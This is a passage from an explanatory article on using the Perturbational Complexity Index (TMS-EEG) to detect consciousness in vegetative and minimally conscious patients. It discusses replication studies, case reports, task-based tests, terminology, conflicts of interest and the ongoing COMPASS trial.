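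Signs of awareness two days after a high score are somewhat better evidence that the patient was aware on the day of the test than signs that appear five months later, because the brain has had less time to change. The best evidence would be a recovered patient's correct memory of something that happened during the recording. Few patients are likely to have such a memory, because severe brain injury often disrupts memory, and failing to remember would prove very little.

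### Why a low score does not establish unconsciousness

Two of the 38 MCS patients scored 0.31 or less despite having shown signs of awareness. The test could therefore also miss conscious patients who show no such signs, and it may well miss them more often, because VS patients often have worse injuries and fewer healthy places to stimulate. If one in five of the 43 VS patients were conscious, or about nine people, PCI would probably miss one or none of them at the sensitivity found in MCS. At a sensitivity of only 70%, it would miss two or three, and the results so far don't rule out a sensitivity that low.

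Some misses would come from the recording. Casarotto and colleagues recommend at least 120 to 150 usable pulses at each site, and more noise in the EEG makes a real response harder to detect. A drowsy patient may drift towards sleep and produce OFF-periods for that reason alone. Operators can interrupt the session to rouse the patient, but they may not notice every lapse. A session also lasts only a few hours, so a patient who is conscious for part of each day could be unconscious throughout it.

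Operators stimulate only a few places in the frontal and parietal cortex, so the index could also miss experience supported by a surviving region elsewhere that has lost its connections to those places. Nobody knows whether very simple experiences, such as a dull pain with nothing else in mind, require a response as complex as those of healthy people who are dreaming. Researchers can't settle this with the benchmark, because the people who reported an experience had otherwise working brains or had recovered enough to communicate.

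A score of zero is even less informative than a low score above zero, because the lack of a response may be due to widespread damage, poorly chosen targets or too weak a pulse. In a patient with severe anoxic damage, widespread loss of cortex is the most likely explanation and the outlook is probably poor, but the MRI and the cause of injury are better evidence for that judgement than the score.

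Doctors also can't predict much about a patient's future from a low score. The patient Rosanova and colleagues followed had a low PCI at first and later regained the ability to communicate. Doctors should therefore not withhold pain relief, stop rehabilitation or withdraw life support because of a low PCI alone.

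## Later patients in Moscow, Milan and Boston

### Repeating the test in Moscow

Sinitsyn and colleagues checked whether the 2016 results would hold in another hospital. They tested 24 patients in Moscow: 11 in VS, 12 in MCS and one who had emerged from MCS. The patients had been injured between two and 56 months earlier. The team used the same equipment as the Milan group and kept the cutoff at 0.31.

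PCImax was above the cutoff in 11 of the 12 MCS patients, a sensitivity of 92%. This is close to the 94.7% found in 2016, although with 12 patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. Across the two studies, PCImax was above the cutoff in 47 of 50 MCS patients.

The Moscow study was only partly independent. Silvia Casarotto, who led the 2016 study, was one of the two people who analysed the TMS-EEG recordings, and Angela Comanducci, also from Milan, read the resting EEGs. Neither knew the patients' bedside diagnoses, so their expectations could hardly have biased the results. But the study doesn't show that a hospital could get the same scores without help from the Milan researchers.

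Four of the 11 VS patients scored above 0.31.

| Cause of injury | Months since injury | Sites stimulated | PCImax | Resting EEG | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 22 | 3 | 0.47 | Mildly abnormal | MCS |
| Anoxia | 9 | 2 | 0.56 | Moderately abnormal | VS |
| Trauma | 6 | 1 | 0.45 | Severely abnormal | VS |
| Anoxia | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | Unusable | Unknown |

The other seven scored between 0.20 and 0.26, so no VS patient was near the cutoff. None scored zero, possibly because only four of the 11 had anoxic injuries. Two of those four scored high, so anoxia alone is a poor reason to skip the test.

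Lesions and fatigue limited how many sites the operators could stimulate. Half of the 24 patients were stimulated at only one site, whereas most patients in the 2016 study had at least three. The only MCS patient with a low score had one site, as did three of the seven low-scoring VS patients, and some of these four might have scored higher at another site. Taking the highest of several values also makes a high score by chance more likely, but that can't explain the two high-scoring VS patients who had only one site.

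We can conclude very little from the outcomes. Of the three high-complexity VS patients whose outcome is known, one improved to MCS, compared with six of eight in 2016, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The patient who improved was also the only VS patient with a mildly abnormal resting EEG, which would have cast doubt on the diagnosis even without PCI. Nobody knows what happened to the seven low-complexity VS patients, so we can't tell whether the high scorers did better.

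### A patient who could not start a movement

A case from Milan shows how much the choice of site can matter. In *Unconsciousness or unresponsiveness in akinetic mutism?*, Comanducci, Casarotto and colleagues (2023) describe a 65-year-old woman with a burst aneurysm at the front of the brain. The bleeding destroyed almost all the tissue that the two anterior cerebral arteries supply, including the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes. She entered a rehabilitation unit eight weeks later, and the weeks below count from that day.

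For the first five weeks she lay awake but showed only reflexes. The staff examined her with the CRS-R at least three times a week and diagnosed VS every time.

The other early tests gave little reason to doubt them. Her resting EEG in week 2 was severely abnormal, with more delta activity relative to alpha than in at least 95% of a comparison group of 40 MCS patients. Her brain responded to flashes and sounds, but the later waves that an unexpected sound usually evokes were missing. Transmission from her motor cortex to her legs and left arm was also severely impaired, and her nerves and muscles were damaged. She might therefore have been unable to respond even if she was conscious.

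In week 3 the team measured PCI at three sites and found the highest value, 0.34, in the right parietal cortex. The table shows how PCI at the other two sites changed as she recovered.

| Week | Bedside diagnosis | PCI, left parietal | PCI, right frontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | VS | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 7 | MCS− | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 19 | MCS+ | 0.47 | 0.32 |

If the operators had stimulated only the frontal site in week 3, they would have classed her as a low-complexity patient. The cortex there gave a slow, simple response like a sleeping person's, which is common near a lesion. Even her best score was only just above the cutoff, so it was fairly weak evidence on its own.

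She first showed signs of awareness in week 6, when she handled objects, and by week 8 she was following things with her eyes. But on some days the staff could again find only reflexes. On one such day the team put her in an MRI scanner and told her to open and close one hand at a time. When they told her to move her right hand, activity rose in the left premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements of the right side. The paper dates this scan to week 6 but describes it among the events of weeks 9 to 11.

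The scan is good evidence, though not proof, that she was trying to obey. The team compared the instruction with rest, and hearing someone mention a hand may activate motor areas without any attempt to move it. In week 17 she began to move her right hand on command, the hand for which the earlier tests had found a working pathway. This makes it much more likely that she was trying to obey during the scan.

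Comanducci and colleagues diagnosed the patient with akinetic mutism, a rare condition in which a person is awake and may be aware but cannot initiate movements. Her MRI fitted this diagnosis, because the injury had cut the frontal lobes off from deeper structures that help start actions. From week 13 the doctors gave her amantadine, a drug that boosts dopamine signalling, and her responses improved as they raised the dose. But she had begun to improve seven weeks before starting the drug, so her case alone can't show how much it contributed.

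She was probably conscious in week 3, when only PCI suggested it. Her injuries are enough to explain her silence, and three weeks later she was showing signs of awareness. But the scan and the hand movements came later still, and she could have regained consciousness after week 3. The case is much better evidence that a person diagnosed with VS can be conscious than that a PCI of 0.34 proves consciousness.

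### An intensive-care patient with no other sign

*Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) describes a critically ill patient in Boston whose PCI was measured soon after a brain injury. Unlike in Milan, where a second test eventually supported PCI, the Boston patient's other assessments together suggested VS, while TMS-EEG gave signs of consciousness. The researchers call the case a proof of concept. It may not be the first use of TMS-EEG so early, because Napolitani, Sarasso and colleagues, a team from Monza and Milan that included Massimini, also describe using it to follow a patient with acute brain injury.

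The weight a high score should carry against several negative tests depends on the error rates. Suppose that 20% of such patients are conscious, and that a task-based test detects 60% of the conscious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A patient who fails the task then has about a 10% chance of being conscious. If PCI detects 95% of conscious patients and has a false-positive rate of 8%, a high score raises that chance to 56%, or to 91% if the false-positive rate is 1%. These figures assume that the two tests make their errors independently, which nobody has shown.

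The Boston case shows that staff can measure PCI in intensive care and that the results can differ from those of all the other tests, but it doesn't establish which test was right.

### What following a command adds

Task-based tests miss many conscious patients. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien and colleagues (2024) found that 25% of 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands did respond on EEG or functional MRI. But the same tests detected a response in only 38% of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands, so a negative result is very weak evidence of unconsciousness.

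Doctors can learn more, however, from a genuine positive result than from a high PCI. The patient must have heard the instruction, understood it, remembered it long enough and chosen to comply. PCI can't show any of this. A patient with a score of 0.50 might understand every word said at the bedside, or might be having a dream unrelated to anything in the room.

A Columbia University study from October 2026 shows what doctors may be able to do with a positive result. According to Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), Jan Claassen's team tested 41 unresponsive patients within days of a brain injury. Each patient wore EEG electrodes and heard a beeping tone through headphones. A recorded voice asked them to change the tone's frequency by trying to open and close their hands, while a computer analysed the EEG and adjusted the tone in real time. After brief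 training, about one in three could control the tone.

Every patient in whom a separate test had already found a hidden response to commands succeeded, and so did some others. The feedback may have helped these others keep trying, or some may have passed by chance, which is the problem Gorenshtein and colleagues found in several older EEG analyses. Controlling a tone is still far from answering a question, but a patient who can do it reliably might learn to signal yes or no, and could then tell staff about pain. Sinitsyn and colleagues suggest trying such interfaces in VS patients with high PCI, which seems a sensible way to combine the two methods.

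The detection rates that supporters of PCI often cite, about 95% of conscious patients for PCI and about 60% for task-based tests, come from different groups of patients. The 95% comes from the 38 MCS patients in the 2016 study, most of them long past the acute stage. The 60% comes from intensive care patients with recent traumatic injuries, who are often sedated, in pain or confused. Massachusetts General Hospital, where the Boston team works, cites the 95% in saying that PCI outperforms other advanced tests.

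The two kinds of test are also designed to detect different things. If both work perfectly, PCI will detect consciousness in an MCS patient who can follow a mirror with their eyes but can't follow an instruction, and a task-based test will not. PCI is probably more sensitive, because the patient doesn't have to do anything. Researchers need to give both tests to the same people to find out how much more sensitive it is.

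### What to call these patients

The difference between the tests has led to a disagreement about terminology. Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues, including Massimini, proposed in *Covert consciousness* (*Brain*, 2025) that doctors use that term for all unresponsive patients with evidence of consciousness, both those who follow commands mentally and those who show only a complex brain response to a pulse. They also want doctors to add qualifiers that suit the case and to counsel families about what the term means.

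A single term would spare families the confusing range of names they now hear for similar findings, such as "cognitive motor dissociation", which means nothing to most people. It would also correct the assumption that an unresponsive patient must be unconscious.

The objection to the term "covert consciousness" is that a high PCI makes consciousness likely but doesn't prove it. A family that hears the term may reasonably believe that doctors have found their relative awake and listening. The panel that preferred "covert awareness" was describing patients who had passed a task-based test, for whom the claim is safer. Fecchio and colleagues used "covert brain complexity" in their title, a term that describes the measurement and leaves open whether the patient is conscious. That term seems better when PCI is the only positive test.

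### Guidelines, equipment and commercial interests

A 2018 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology and two other US bodies suggests, according to Sinitsyn and colleagues, that PCI can help to distinguish MCS from VS "to a mildly important degree". The European Academy of Neurology went further in 2020 and recommended TMS-EEG as one part of a wider assessment. In the same year, an expert group of the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology proposed starting with simpler tests and using TMS-EEG when they are inconclusive. The Milan team followed this order with the woman described above.

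The newest expert advice is a 2026 review in which Ziemann and colleagues recommend TMS-EEG protocols for clinical practice. The group, which includes Massimini and Casarotto, specializes in the technique, so its advice carries less weight than a guideline from a body with no stake in the method.

Few hospitals have put these findings into practice. When the Curing Coma Campaign, an international research initiative, surveyed clinicians who treat these patients, fewer than 10% had access to advanced tests of this kind. TMS-EEG needs a stimulator, a navigation system, a cooling unit, an amplifier that can withstand the magnetic pulse, and someone who can recognise a bad recording in time to correct it. Most of this equipment is too bulky for a crowded intensive-care room, and standard hospital EEG uses about 19 electrodes instead of the 60 used for TMS-EEG. Seizures are a smaller concern because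 they occur in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions of ordinary use, though researchers have yet to establish the risk soon after a severe injury.

A trial at the University of Wisconsin is testing a simpler version of the test. DecenTrialz's *Validation of Presence-IP1.0 for Detection of Consciousness Using Reduced-Montage TMS-EEG* (2026) describes an algorithm that works in real time with fewer electrodes, which the researchers plan to test on 30 healthy adults, awake and asleep. Success would make the test easier to use, but the trial would not measure how often injured, unconscious brains score high.

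Some of the people who developed PCI could profit from its spread. In the 2023 case report, Massimini declared that he is a co-founder and shareholder of Intrinsic Powers, a spin-off of the University of Milan, and Casarotto declared that she is an adviser and shareholder. Giulio Tononi, whose theory inspired the index, has a financial interest in the company and holds patent rights. These interests are a good reason to want a replication by people with no shares in the company and no help from Milan, though they don't make the results wrong, and the blinded analysis in Moscow is a safeguard.

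### COMPASS and decisions about life support

The largest test under way is COMPASS, a trial of 120 intensive-care patients in Boston and Madison. It began in November 2024 and should finish in August 2029. It enrols adults who had a brain injury in the past 28 days and do not follow commands. According to TrialX's *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness*, the researchers want to show that TMS-EEG detects 95% of the patients whom other tests identify as conscious, and that it predicts how disabled patients in an acute vegetative state will be six months after the injury.

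For the first aim, the researchers combine up to five behavioural examinations with task-based EEG and, where possible, functional MRI. A patient counts as conscious if any of these is positive, according to the copy of the trial record in Syfrah (2024). COMPASS will therefore compare PCI with task-based tests in the same people, a comparison that the figures of 95% and 60% do not provide.

This standard suits a study of sensitivity, but it can't establish the false-positive rate. A patient like the one in Boston, with a high PCI and no other positive result, would count as a false positive even if fully conscious. Errors in the task-based tests could also make PCI look less sensitive than it is. If the task-based EEG wrongly flags 5% of unconscious patients as conscious, those whom PCI correctly classifies as unconscious will count as misses. The sensitivity estimate will also be fairly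 imprecise. If 60 of the 120 patients count as conscious and PCI detects 57 of them, the confidence interval will run from about 86% to 99%.

The second aim matters because families often decide about life support within days. In the 2024 NIH grant abstract of the same title, the investigators write that these patients die most often because life support is withdrawn after a poor prognosis. They hope TMS-EEG will prevent its withdrawal from people who could recover.

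Those decisions make prognosis hard to study. If doctors expect a patient to do badly and the family withdraws support, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the doctors were right. Any test that tends to agree with the doctors will look more accurate than it is. COMPASS adjusts for age, the severity of the coma and the type of injury, and the people who rate disability at six months will not know the earlier findings on consciousness. Even with both steps, researchers cannot know what would have happened to the patients who died after support was withdrawn.

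Testing patients in intensive care adds the risk that sedation affects the score. COMPASS requires only that staff can stop a patient's continuous sedation for at least ten minutes, and some of the drug may still be in the brain after that. Propofol and midazolam both lower PCI in healthy people, so a low score might reflect the drug. Remaining sedation would be a less likely explanation for a high score.

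For a family, a high score is a good reason to wait and repeat the tests, but it doesn't settle whether to continue life support. A conscious patient may never regain independence, and some people would not want to live that way. The family also needs to know how much recovery is likely and what the patient would have accepted.
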